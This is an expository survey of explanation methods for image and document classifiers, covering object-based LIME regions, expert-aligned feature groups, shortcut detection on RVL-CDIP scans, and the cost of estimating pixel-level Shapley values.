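Many people would rather have one score for "the dog" than separate scores for six pieces of it. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) presents DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with objects found by another neural network. The paper mainly uses Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained to outline whatever is visible in a picture.

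SAM's outlines overlap, since it may outline both a car and the car's windscreen. DSEG-LIME uses this to build a hierarchy:

1. Discard outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
2. For each pair of outlines, calculate what share of one lies inside the other. If 980 of a windscreen's 1,000 pixels lie inside the car, the share is 0.98, and the windscreen becomes a part of the car.
3. Start with the largest objects, add any leftover areas to the nearest one, and score them with LIME.
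4. If the user wants more detail, divide the highest-scoring objects into their parts and score again.

Knab and colleagues tested this on 100 pictures, using a similar number of regions for every algorithm (about 21 on average). They highlighted up to three high-scoring regions per picture, then checked whether the prediction changed when they removed those regions and whether it stayed the same when they kept only those regions. They also asked 87 people to rate the explanations of 20 pictures on a scale from 1 to 5.

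| Source of the regions | Prediction changed after removal | Prediction survived on its own | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

Objects did much better on removal, but Watershed was slightly ahead on survival. On removal, objects led SLIC by 33 pictures on this network, but by only 16, 8 and 3 on three others.

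Part of the objects' lead may come from the colour used to hide regions, since Knab and colleagues computed the scores by filling each hidden region with its mean colour. A whole dog contains many colours, so filling it with their mean removes most of the detail, whereas a SLIC region of plain fur hardly changes. Repeating the test with a fixed colour could show how much of the lead comes from the objects themselves.

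### The zebra's stripes

Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how a model works. Participants ranked the explanations by how well they explained the predicted label, so an outline of an airliner is an obvious favourite for the label "airliner". Watershed regions preserved the prediction most often, yet people gave them the second-lowest rating.

The removal test shows that the prediction often depended on something inside the outline. But when the label names an object, the whole object is a safe guess, because its outline contains the ears, the fur and the tail and will score highly whichever of them the model uses.

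Scoring whole objects can hide which parts of them influenced the prediction. In one of Knab and colleagues' own examples, a model labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra, with a probability of 17%. When DSEG-LIME scored whole objects, it highlighted the entire animal, which doesn't explain why the model preferred "zebra" to "horse". When it divided the animal into parts, it highlighted the areas with zebra-like stripes.

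Dividing objects into parts gave more detail but weakened DSEG-LIME's results. Removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 45 pictures, down from 72 with whole objects, compared with 39 for SLIC. Keeping only those regions preserved the prediction for 63 pictures, compared with 74 for SLIC. Much of DSEG-LIME's advantage therefore depended on using large units.

SAM can also miss an object. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it treated the whole picture as one segment, so DSEG-LIME had no separate segments to compare. SLIC does not recognize objects, but it still divided the picture into pieces that LIME could score.

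### Drawing a region and changing its colour

LIMEcraft lets users choose the outline. A doctor, for example, can draw around a skin lesion or upload an existing outline. The software divides the inside and outside into superpixels separately, so no superpixel can contain both lesion and healthy skin. The user also decides how finely to divide each part.

Hryniewska and colleagues also address a limit of all region-based explanations. A doctor can't tell from a high score for the lesion whether the model used its colour, shape or position. LIMEcraft therefore lets users edit these properties and run the model again, which comes close to testing an attribute.

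One test used a photograph of an ordinary mole. The model, which sorts lesions into seven classes with only 65% accuracy, classified the mole correctly, giving that class a probability of 54.8%.

| Edit | Most probable class | Probability of "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mole | 54.8% |
| Different colour for the lesion | Benign keratosis, at 99.8% | At most 0.2% |
| Larger lesion | Melanoma, at 52.9% | About 46% |
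| Hair removed | Melanoma | 33.5% |

Changing a lesion's colour or size could reasonably change the diagnosis, but removing a few hairs should not. Hryniewska and colleagues say that removing the hair did not drastically change the prediction, yet the prediction went from a harmless mole to a suspected cancer. The edit also filled the gaps with artificial skin, which the model may have reacted to instead. This is one photograph and a weak model, but the edits revealed a sensitivity to hair removal that a high score for the lesion would not have shown.

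### Comparing regions with the experts' own

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures how well automatically generated groups of features match the units that experts use. One of its six datasets contains 1,015 images from gallbladder operations, on which surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the area where they look for the bile duct. Another contains 28,868 chest X-rays, on which a separate model outlined 14 structures such as the heart and the left lung. Because a model drew these outlines, they only approximate a radiologist's own units.

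For both datasets, a group $g$ gets its best overlap with any expert region $g^*$, using the same coefficient as in the malaria study:

$$A(g) = \max_{g^*} \frac{|g \cap g^*|}{|g \cup g^*|}$$

Each pixel then gets the average $A$ of the groups that contain it, or 0 if none do. The FIXScore is the average over all $d$ pixels, where $G_i$ is the set of groups containing pixel $i$:

$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i} A(g)$$

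A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Groups | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SAM | 0.36 | 0.32 |

On the surgery images, treating the whole image as one group scored highest. The whole image contains every region the experts marked, so its overlap with a region is the share of the image that the region covers. Its score of 0.46 means that the largest marked region covers 46% of the image on average. The whole image is still useless as a unit of explanation, because every part of it gets the same score.

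The formula also gives low scores to small groups that fit perfectly. If an algorithm cuts the liver into ten equal pieces without crossing its border, each piece has an overlap of 0.1. Patches may therefore score poorly partly because they are small. Because the benchmark measures size and fit together, a low score doesn't show which was wrong.

Jin and colleagues write that Quickshift did better than patches and Watershed on both datasets, but in their figures Watershed did slightly better than Quickshift on the surgery images. SAM did better than both on those images, while Quickshift did best on the X-rays.

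A third image dataset consists of maps of matter in the universe, in which cosmologists look for empty areas and dense clusters. Every method in the table, including random grouping, scored between 0.54 and 0.56 on it, so the score hardly distinguishes them.

The benchmark also covers text and time series. On messages that people rated for politeness, single words scored 0.69, phrases 0.64 and sentences 0.61. On recordings of changing light from the sky, equal slices of time scored at most 0.06, while groups of similar slices reached 0.26. *T-FIX* (2025), a follow-up for explanations written as text, notes that the original benchmark can score only groups of inputs.

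None of these scores involves a model's prediction. Groups that match the organs perfectly would make an explanation easier for a surgeon to read, but if the model relies on glare from a metal instrument, the glare would need its own group.

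## Scanned documents and an identification code that superpixels hid

A model receives a scanned page as pixels, like a photograph, but people divide it into headings, columns, table cells and margins. Superpixels tend to break up lines of black type and cut the white paper at arbitrary places. In September 2026, Telnoff and colleagues tested how much this affects LIME's explanations.

They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes of equal size, such as letters, memos and invoices. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) traces the pages to about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Most of the documents date from the 1950s to 2006.

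The classifier was ResNet-50, an image network that Telnoff and colleagues trained on 320,000 of the pages. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the model often confused. The labels for these classes are also less reliable than most. Larson and Leach checked every page by hand and found label errors on 14% to 17% of the pages in each of them, compared with 10.5% in the whole collection.

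### Text boxes, grids and superpixels

Telnoff and colleagues compared four kinds of unit:

- superpixels from Quickshift or SLIC
- text boxes, the rectangles that optical character recognition (OCR) software draws around the text it finds
- a plain grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the text
- text boxes plus the background, either as one unit or cut up by a grid

LIME hid units by painting them black, and each unit had a 50% chance of being hidden in any altered page. Higher scores in the table are better, except for deletion, where lower is better.

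| Units | Stability | Local R-squared | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, background as one unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 background grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
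| Text boxes, 10 × 10 background grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 30 × 10 background grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text instead lists a deletion area of 0.389 for the plain grid and swaps the deletion areas of SLIC and Quickshift.

If the units were ranked at random, the insertion and deletion areas would be equal on average, because restoring units in random order produces the same kinds of partly blackened page as removing them. Quickshift's areas differ by only 0.007, so its ranking was hardly better than chance. Both areas are also below 0.1, so the model rarely recognised a partly blackened page. LIME blackens about half the units in every altered page, so the model's output probably changed very little between the pages LIME had to learn from.

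Text boxes with the background as a single unit did worse than chance on these tests, even though they had the highest R-squared.

The text boxes' lead on insertion may be partly an artefact of how the background is treated. When only the text boxes are units, the background presumably stays visible throughout, so a restored line of text reappears on white paper. With the other units, it reappears on a mostly black page. Making the background a unit too lowered the insertion area from 0.764 to 0.179, even though the text boxes were the same.

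### Fewer units or better borders

Telnoff and colleagues say the results are better because the new units follow the structure of the page and are often fewer in number. Their figures suggest that the number of units matters more for stability than whether they follow the page's structure. The plain grid was the most stable, even though it cuts through lines of text. The text boxes became less stable as the background grid became finer, and from the 10 × 10 grid onwards they were less stable than SLIC.

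A rough calculation shows why. Suppose LIME tests 1,000 altered pages, and the model's output varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. A unit's score is roughly the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The standard error of that difference is about 0.013, regardless of the number of units. If the units' effects add up to 0.4, the average effect with 16 units is 0.025, about twice the standard error. With 160 units, it is 0.0025, a fifth of the standard error, so much of the ranking is due to chance. Testing more altered pages reduces the problem, and Telnoff and colleagues found that stability rose as they increased the number from 100 to 8,000.

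Comparing options with similar stability helps show what the borders contribute. SLIC and the text boxes with a 10 × 10 background grid are close on stability and on everything else. Insertion is 0.374 for SLIC and 0.389 for the text boxes, and deletion is 0.089 and 0.084. Drawing borders around the text made little difference here. This evidence is indirect because the two options may have had different numbers of units. A direct test would set SLIC to produce as many regions as there are text boxes.

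An earlier study, *DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that borders explain only part of the gap. It builds units from the ink on the page, thickening the ink in three ways so that neighbouring marks merge into words, lines or blocks of text. It splits the background into patches. It then removes one unit at a time, painting text white and background black, and divides the fall in the model's output by the unit's area.

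The score is the gap between the results of removing the most important parts of a page first and removing the least important first, so higher is better. For ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, DocXplain scored 40.7 and LIME with SLIC superpixels scored 8.9. But Occlusion, which slides a plain square across the page to hide what is under it, scored 37.3 without any knowledge of the layout. Occlusion and DocXplain both leave most of the page visible, while LIME does not. This difference may explain more of the gap between LIME's score and the other two than the shape of the units does.

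### The code on the page

During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on the documents to keep track of them. Larson and Leach found codes on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same class, perhaps because they came from the same files. On handwritten pages, about 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5.

Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on details of the codes, such as their position, size and text. It chose the right class out of 16 for 69% of pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

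They also trained their own ResNet-50. When they erased the codes from the test pages, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. When they erased the codes from the training pages as well, accuracy was 90.2%, so the network could do almost as well without the codes.

Most of the loss was on pages whose label was wrong or doubtful, where image models lost 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with only 2 to 4 on the rest. For example, if someone had filed a budget among the invoices, its code would point to the recorded label, "invoice", even though its contents would suggest "budget".

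Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, had already identified the codes as a bias in the collection. They reported that 25% to 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on irrelevant features. This share is much larger than the loss of accuracy, but a model can rely on a code even for a prediction it would have got right without one.

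Telnoff and colleagues checked whether LIME's explanations would reveal the shortcut. They inspected 60 pages by hand, and LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the features were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked the code among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so an analyst who looked only at the few most important regions would have missed it.

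### Where the code's score goes

Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC merges the small code with the paper around it, which dilutes the code's score. Hiding the merged region also hides the code, so merging lowers the score only if the rest of the region cancels part of the code's effect. If the code adds 0.4 to the probability of "invoice" and a line of text in the same superpixel subtracts 0.3, the superpixel scores only 0.1. Blank paper can have a similar effect, since painting it black puts a new mark on the page that may change the prediction.

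The code also gets a lower score if a border runs through it. Suppose the 0.4 depends on the whole code being visible, and SLIC splits the code among three superpixels. Of LIME's altered pages that show one piece, only a quarter also show the other two. Each piece therefore scores 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 if all altered pages have equal weight. A heading worth 0.15 would rank above all three pieces, although the code matters far more. A text box around the whole code would score 0.4.

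The plain grid was the most stable option, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so a code always shares its cell with a lot of other material.

### Shortcuts that are not text

The evidence comes from one classifier, three classes and 60 pages. Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages because text boxes had ranked the code first on them, so the comparison excludes any pages where SLIC found a code that text boxes missed. Erasing the code from each of the 15 pages and running the classifier again would show how much those predictions depended on it. Painting over the code in white would be better than using black, because white leaves an ordinary blank margin.

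Text boxes also suit this shortcut because OCR software detects the kind of mark the model was using. If a model relied on punch holes, a folder's edge or the grey tone of a particular scanner, text boxes alone would provide no unit for it. Units that cover the background, such as DocXplain's, would at least include the holes and the edge.

The boxes also depend on the OCR software. Larson and Leach ran two OCR programs, Textract and Tesseract, on the whole collection. The two word lists overlapped by less than half on a typical invoice or budget, and by only 9% on handwritten pages. Textract found no text on 54% of file folders. Saifullah and colleagues avoided OCR in DocXplain because it may work poorly on handwriting.

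### Comparing a word with a piece of the image

ResNet-50 receives only the image of a page. Newer document models such as LayoutLMv3 also receive the words from OCR, their order and their coordinates. These models can still use the shortcut. LayoutLMv3's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.7% when Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages. Explaining such a model requires comparing the score of a word with the score of a piece of the image.

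*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses whole words and square image patches as units. Each word gets separate scores for its text, its place in the reading order and its position on the page.

These units contain different amounts of input. A token reaches the model as 768 numbers, and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel also has 768. A word made of four tokens has 3,072, so adding up the scores of its numbers could make it look important just because it is long. DocXEval corrects for this with

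$$a_k = \frac{\min_j |G_j|}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} a_i$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of numbers in unit $k$, $a_i$ is the score of number $i$, and the fraction is the size of the smallest unit divided by the size of unit $k$. A patch or a one-token word keeps its full score, and a four-token word keeps a quarter of its score.

This correction works like dividing a time segment's score by its length, and it has the same weakness when the evidence isn't evenly spread. If an identification code has four tokens that score 0.4 in total, its corrected score is 0.1, which ranks below a one-token word that scores 0.15. An analyst could then miss the code even when its borders are perfect. The corrected scores also no longer add up to the change in the model's output, so DocXEval checks the sum rule on the uncorrected scores.

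Saifullah and colleagues chose what replaces a removed unit by trying several options for each type of input and keeping the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reason that every option removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from unnatural inputs. But an option may also reduce accuracy less because it fails to hide the information, as when mean colours failed to hide the dog in Sokol and Flach's example.

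In a comparison of 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets, using 17 measures of quality, occlusion was the most reliable overall, although many differences between methods were not statistically significant. KernelSHAP did poorly on most criteria, but it had only 200 altered inputs per explanation. A page with 200 words needs 600 word scores and 196 image patch scores, so KernelSHAP would have to estimate 796 scores from 200 results. Its poor performance is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values themselves.

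The best methods gave different results for what LayoutLMv3 relied on when it classified RVL-CDIP pages. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of units in each explanation and counted how many came from each type of input. Most came from the image when the explanation used occlusion or the model's attention, but from the text when it used Integrated Gradients. An analyst who used only one of these methods could be wrong about whether the words or the look of the page mattered more.

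A single word can seem to count for or against a prediction, depending on whether its scores are kept separate or combined. On one budget page, Integrated Gradients gave the text of the identification number a strong positive score and its position on the page a negative one. When Saifullah and colleagues combined the number's scores, the total was strongly negative.

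## The cost of scoring every pixel of an image

In the DocXEval comparison, KernelSHAP had to estimate 796 scores from 200 altered pages. Scoring every pixel of a photograph poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which require 50,176 scores even if each pixel's three colour values share one score.

Each extra unit doubles the number of model runs in an exact Shapley calculation. The times below assume a model that processes 1,000 pictures per second.

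| Units | Sets of units | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 49 | About 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 18,000 years |
| 50,176 | A number with 15,105 digits | |

In the timing tests of *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), the brute-force calculation handled at most 20 features in 20 seconds. Anyone explaining an image network with more than 20 features has to estimate the Shapley values.

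### Adding pixels in random order

Random-order sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value, but averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Each order takes about one model run per unit, so a single order of all the pixels takes about 50,000 runs, or 50 seconds, and gives one measurement of each pixel's effect. If the effects simply add up, that one order gives every score exactly. Otherwise a pixel's effect depends on which pixels arrived before it, and the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

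### Solving for all the scores at once

KernelSHAP's linear fit gets more out of each run. Every run says something about every score, because each unit was either present or absent.

The fit needs enough runs to determine the scores. Suppose three units $a$, $b$ and $c$ must share a total of 1, and the only altered input, with just $c$ present, raises the output by 0.4. Then $c$ gets 0.4, and $a$ and $b$ share 0.6, which could be split as 0.3 and 0.3, 0.6 and 0, or 5 and −4.4. Software can pick the most even split, but that is a convention, not a finding about the model. With $d$ units and a known total, there are $d-1$ unknowns, so a linear fit without further assumptions needs runs on at least $d-1$ different sets of units, plus the two runs that establish the total. For the photograph, that is 50,177 runs.

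Most current versions run each set together with its complement, the set of all the units it leaves out. This doubles the minimum, since the sum rule already links the two and each pair supplies only one new equation. But it also makes the estimates much more accurate, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split the model's output $v$ into two parts:

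$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) + v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

The even part has the same value for a set and its complement. A unit's contributions to it in one order and in the reversed order cancel, so the even part adds nothing to any Shapley value. Running the model on each set together with its complement keeps the even part from affecting the fit.

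Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured the errors on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are known. With ten model runs per unit on the Communities dataset, the median error was about 30% of the overall size of the scores for basic KernelSHAP and 13% for the version in the SHAP software, which samples sets in pairs without repeats. Their own version, Leverage SHAP, reduced this to 10% by drawing every set size equally often.

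They also proved that the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $n \log n$, only slightly faster than the number of units $n$. The guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions, because the error bound grows as the best linear formula fits worse. At a fixed number of runs per unit, the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of units. With ten runs per pixel, the table recording which pixels were present in each run has 25 billion entries.

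A regression and a random order are hard to compare sample for sample because their samples take different numbers of runs. In a ten-unit example in *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, a pair of opposite orders gave more precise scores than a pair of sets, but took 20 runs instead of two. The regression was therefore the better choice when runs took a lot of compute. Fumagalli and colleagues gave several methods the same number of runs, about 100 per unit. The table shows the mean squared error, which can't be compared between columns because the outputs have different scales.

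| Method | Photograph in 16 patches | Crime data with 101 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the odd part and includes selected interactions. Both do much better than a plain linear fit, but at 100 runs per unit, our photograph would need five million runs.

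### Sharing 0.8 among 50,176 pixels

More runs would help only to a limited extent, because dividing the same total among more features makes the average score smaller. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the baseline, the scores must add up to 0.8. Fifty regions then average 0.016 each, while 50,176 pixels average 0.000016. Individual pixels can score far above the average, especially if others have negative scores, but most can't.

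In a deliberately extreme model, the noise in such scores can be larger than the scores themselves. Suppose the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as soon as a certain number of units is visible, no matter which ones. In each random order, one unit gets the whole 0.8 and the others get nothing. The correct score for every unit is $0.8/d$, but after $m$ orders the standard error is $\sqrt{(d-1)/m}$ times that score. Reducing the error to 10% of the score takes $100(d-1)$ orders.

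| | 50 regions | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| True score of each unit | 0.016 | 0.000016 |
| Orders needed | 4,900 | 5 million |
| Model runs | 240,000 | 250 billion |
| Time at 1,000 runs per second | 4 minutes | 8 years |

Real classifiers respond more gradually, so they need fewer orders, but the direction is the same.

Hiding random sets of pixels also reveals little about where the evidence is. Suppose the cat's ear covers 1,000 pixels and each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. In about 95% of the altered pictures, between 47% and 53% of the ear remains, and practically none show the cat without its ear. If the ear is one superpixel, which is hidden or kept as a whole, half of the pictures show the cat without it.

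Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, tested explanation methods with increasing numbers of units. They explained neural operators, networks that learn to predict physical processes such as fluid flow. These networks accept the same input on a coarse or a fine grid, so the researchers could change the number of units without changing the model. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with reference scores for a simple equation of fluid flow.

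| Grid points scored | Runs for KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |

With 1,024 units, KernelSHAP's scores were almost unrelated to the reference, partly because the number of runs per unit fell from 16 to two. If KernelSHAP ran its sets in pairs, as the SHAP software does, 2,048 runs supplied only 1,023 equations for 1,023 unknowns, with no extra equations to average out the noise. Keeping to 16 runs per unit would take about 800,000 runs for our photograph.

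The reference is an estimate from 300,000 runs. It is probably noisier for finer grids, which could partly explain why the other two columns decline less. The figures also come from grid points in simulations, so they may not carry over exactly to photographs.

### Reading 50,176 scores

Even if every pixel's score were perfect, there would be too many to use one by one. Reading them at one per second would take 14 hours. A heat map shows them all at once, but the reader sees bright patches and so groups the pixels by eye. Software usually scales the colours to the largest score, so a map of pure noise can look as vivid as a meaningful one.

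Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) noted in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* that explanations generally show only the $K$ highest-scoring features. $K$ is usually fixed in advance, but it's less clear what it should be. The CFPB's comment that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is a regulator's judgement about letters to loan applicants. The 87 people in Knab and colleagues' study compared different kinds of region, not different numbers of regions.

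A short list of pixels can also leave out nearly all of the 0.8. If it is spread evenly across the pixels, the first 100 account for 0.2% of it.

### What each shortcut gives up

There are several ways to avoid estimating every pixel's Shapley value from random sets.

| Approach | Model runs for one photograph | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Group the pixels into 49 regions | About 4,900, at 100 per region | Differences within a region |
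| Look for a few important pixels | Possibly thousands, if few pixels matter | Evidence spread thinly over many pixels |
| Use gradients | From one to a few hundred, forwards and backwards | Models without useful gradients, and usually exact Shapley values |
| Use an exact algorithm for trees | No sampling | All models that aren't trees |
| Train a network to predict the scores | A few, after training | Training time, and any guarantee for a particular picture |

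Only grouping pixels addresses all three difficulties. It reduces the number of model runs, raises the average score and shortens the list of scores. A few hundred runs can be enough. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, KernelSHAP gained little from using more than 400 altered images.

The newest estimators also work best with units in this range. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses each pair of sets based on earlier results. It uses a statistical model to predict the outputs and estimate how uncertain each prediction is, then runs the explained model on the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 explanation tasks, the method had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it sometimes needed about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

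Choosing the sets also takes time. With 111 units, it took less than a minute for 1,024 runs, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 runs on the larger tasks. ShapleyOG was therefore the better choice when a single model run took a tenth of a second or more, while OddSHAP was faster when a run took a hundredth of a second. ShaplEIG, an earlier method of the same type, needed up to 23 hours to choose 2,048 sets.

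The image tests used only 14 to 16 regions. Rundel and colleagues also tried one task with 1,024 units, but they leave open whether the advantage holds for much larger numbers. Scoring every pixel of our photograph would take 100,354 runs for the method's fixed starting set alone.

### Looking for a few important pixels

If only a few pixels matter, a method can find them with fewer runs than there are pixels. The usual tool is the LASSO, a linear fit with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients:

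$$\sum_z \Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\phi_i|$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more coefficients become exactly zero. In compressed sensing theory, the number of runs needed grows with the number of units that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of units. Scoring an image in which a hundred of 50,176 pixels matter might then take a few thousand runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this theory in *ProxySPEX* as a rough guide for choosing the number of runs, but caution that it doesn't strictly apply to their problem.

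They preferred the LASSO to SHAP as a comparison for long texts because, in earlier tests with many units, SHAP's scores had an R-squared below zero, which is worse than guessing the average output. That test somewhat favours the LASSO because it measures how well a formula predicts the outputs for random sets, which is what the LASSO is fitted to do. Shapley values give more weight to very small and very large sets.

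The assumption that only a few pixels matter is more plausible for an image of a tiny parasite in a blood cell than for one of a cat's fur. When thousands of similar pixels each contribute a little, the LASSO may drop them all or keep an arbitrary few. Its penalty also shrinks the remaining scores, so they may not add up to 0.8. One can instead compute all the scores and display only the top $K$, which makes the explanation easier to read but saves no computation.

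### One gradient for all the pixels

One backward pass calculates the gradient for all of a network's inputs and takes roughly as long as a few forward passes. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps therefore needs 50 forward and backward passes whether the picture has 784 pixels or 50,176, though each pass takes longer on the larger picture.

Class activation maps take even less computation. They combine the feature maps of a late layer of the network into a heat map, which requires only one forward and one backward pass, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). But such a layer may have a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so the software has to enlarge 49 scores into a smooth map that covers the photograph's 50,176 pixels.

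Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree, as they did for the smaller of two numbers, but there is reason to expect them to come closer when the units are many and very small. Halfway through adding pixels in a random order, as Shapley values do, about half the pixels in every part of the picture are present. This resembles the midpoint of the Integrated Gradients path, where every pixel is at half strength. Stiller and colleagues show that for a smooth model, under certain conditions on how the units are divided, Shapley values approach the Integrated Gradients result as the units get finer.

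For a photograph, though, one halfway picture is covered in specks and the other is faded, and a classifier that detects edges may react strongly to the specks. The theory is a reason to take Integrated Gradients seriously for pixels, but the two methods aren't interchangeable.

Gradients also fail when the output changes in steps. When Stiller and colleagues replaced the predicted value with a yes-or-no result, Integrated Gradients gave every unit a score of zero. An image classifier's probabilities normally change smoothly, so this matters mainly when explaining the final decision.

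### Exact scores for tree models

Tree models allow exact scores to be computed without going through every set of pixels. Each path through a tree tests only some of the pixels and ends at a leaf, which adds a fixed value to the prediction. A pixel that the path never tests gets no credit from that leaf.

For the others, imagine that every pixel arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When pixel $i$ arrives at time $p$, each other pixel is already present with probability $p$. The pixel's Shapley value for one leaf is therefore

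$$\phi_i = r\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\big(1 - p + p\,q_j\big)\,dp$$

Here $r$ is the leaf's value times the share of training pictures that reach it, and the product covers the other pixels on the path. The factor $q_j$ measures how much the expected contribution grows once pixel $j$ is known, and is 0 if the picture fails a test on that pixel.

If a leaf worth 1 sits behind two tests, and half the training pictures pass each test, then $r$ is 1/4. For a picture that passes both, each $q$ is 2. The integral of $1 + p$ is 3/2, so each pixel gets 3/8. The two pixels together get 3/4, the leaf's value of 1 minus the starting value of 1/4.

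*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calculates this integral from the product's values at eight points. That was enough to match the computer's rounding precision, even when a path tested up to 48 different pixels. The running time depends on the size of the trees, not on the number of sets of pixels.

They timed it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. With 10,000 trees, explaining 1,000 pictures took 5.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and 2.4 seconds on a graphics chip. The older TreeSHAP algorithm took 51.8 seconds on the same ordinary processor. In a later comparison on graphics chips, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was faster than their method in 17 of 18 tests.

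The scores are exact for one definition of absence, which fills in missing pixels using the proportions of training pictures recorded in the tree. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that two trees with identical predictions can therefore get different scores. Few people would choose trees to recognise a cat in a photograph. An analyst can train trees to imitate a neural network and explain the trees instead, but the scores then describe the imitation unless a method such as RegressionMSR corrects for its errors.

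### Networks that predict Shapley values

The last approach moves most of the work to a training stage. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network, the explainer, to look at an input and predict all its Shapley values at once. Nobody has to compute the correct values for it to learn from. Training draws an input $x$ and a random set $S$, runs the original model with only the units in $S$ present, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

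$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

The sets come from KernelSHAP's distribution, so the method fits KernelSHAP's regression across a whole dataset. A final shift makes the scores satisfy the sum rule. FastSHAP's tests included 224-by-224-pixel images. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses the same method for models that answer questions about images, because accurate sampling can take thousands of runs per input.

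OperatorSHAP, the trained network in Stiller and colleagues' comparison, adapts this idea to grids of any size. Its correlation with the reference was still 0.90 for 1,024 units, and 0.83 for the yes-or-no output on which Integrated Gradients returned only zeros. On the ordinary output, Integrated Gradients was slightly more accurate and needed no training. Where the two methods were equally faithful, Integrated Gradients took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation as OperatorSHAP.

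Stiller and colleagues counted the model runs used to train the explainer and found that it needed fewer runs in total than sampling after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. A hospital that explained 50 scans a day would reach the lower figure in about seven months and the higher one in about 20 years. If it replaced its classifier in the meantime, it would have to train the explainer again.

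## Long prompts with a thousand parts that act together

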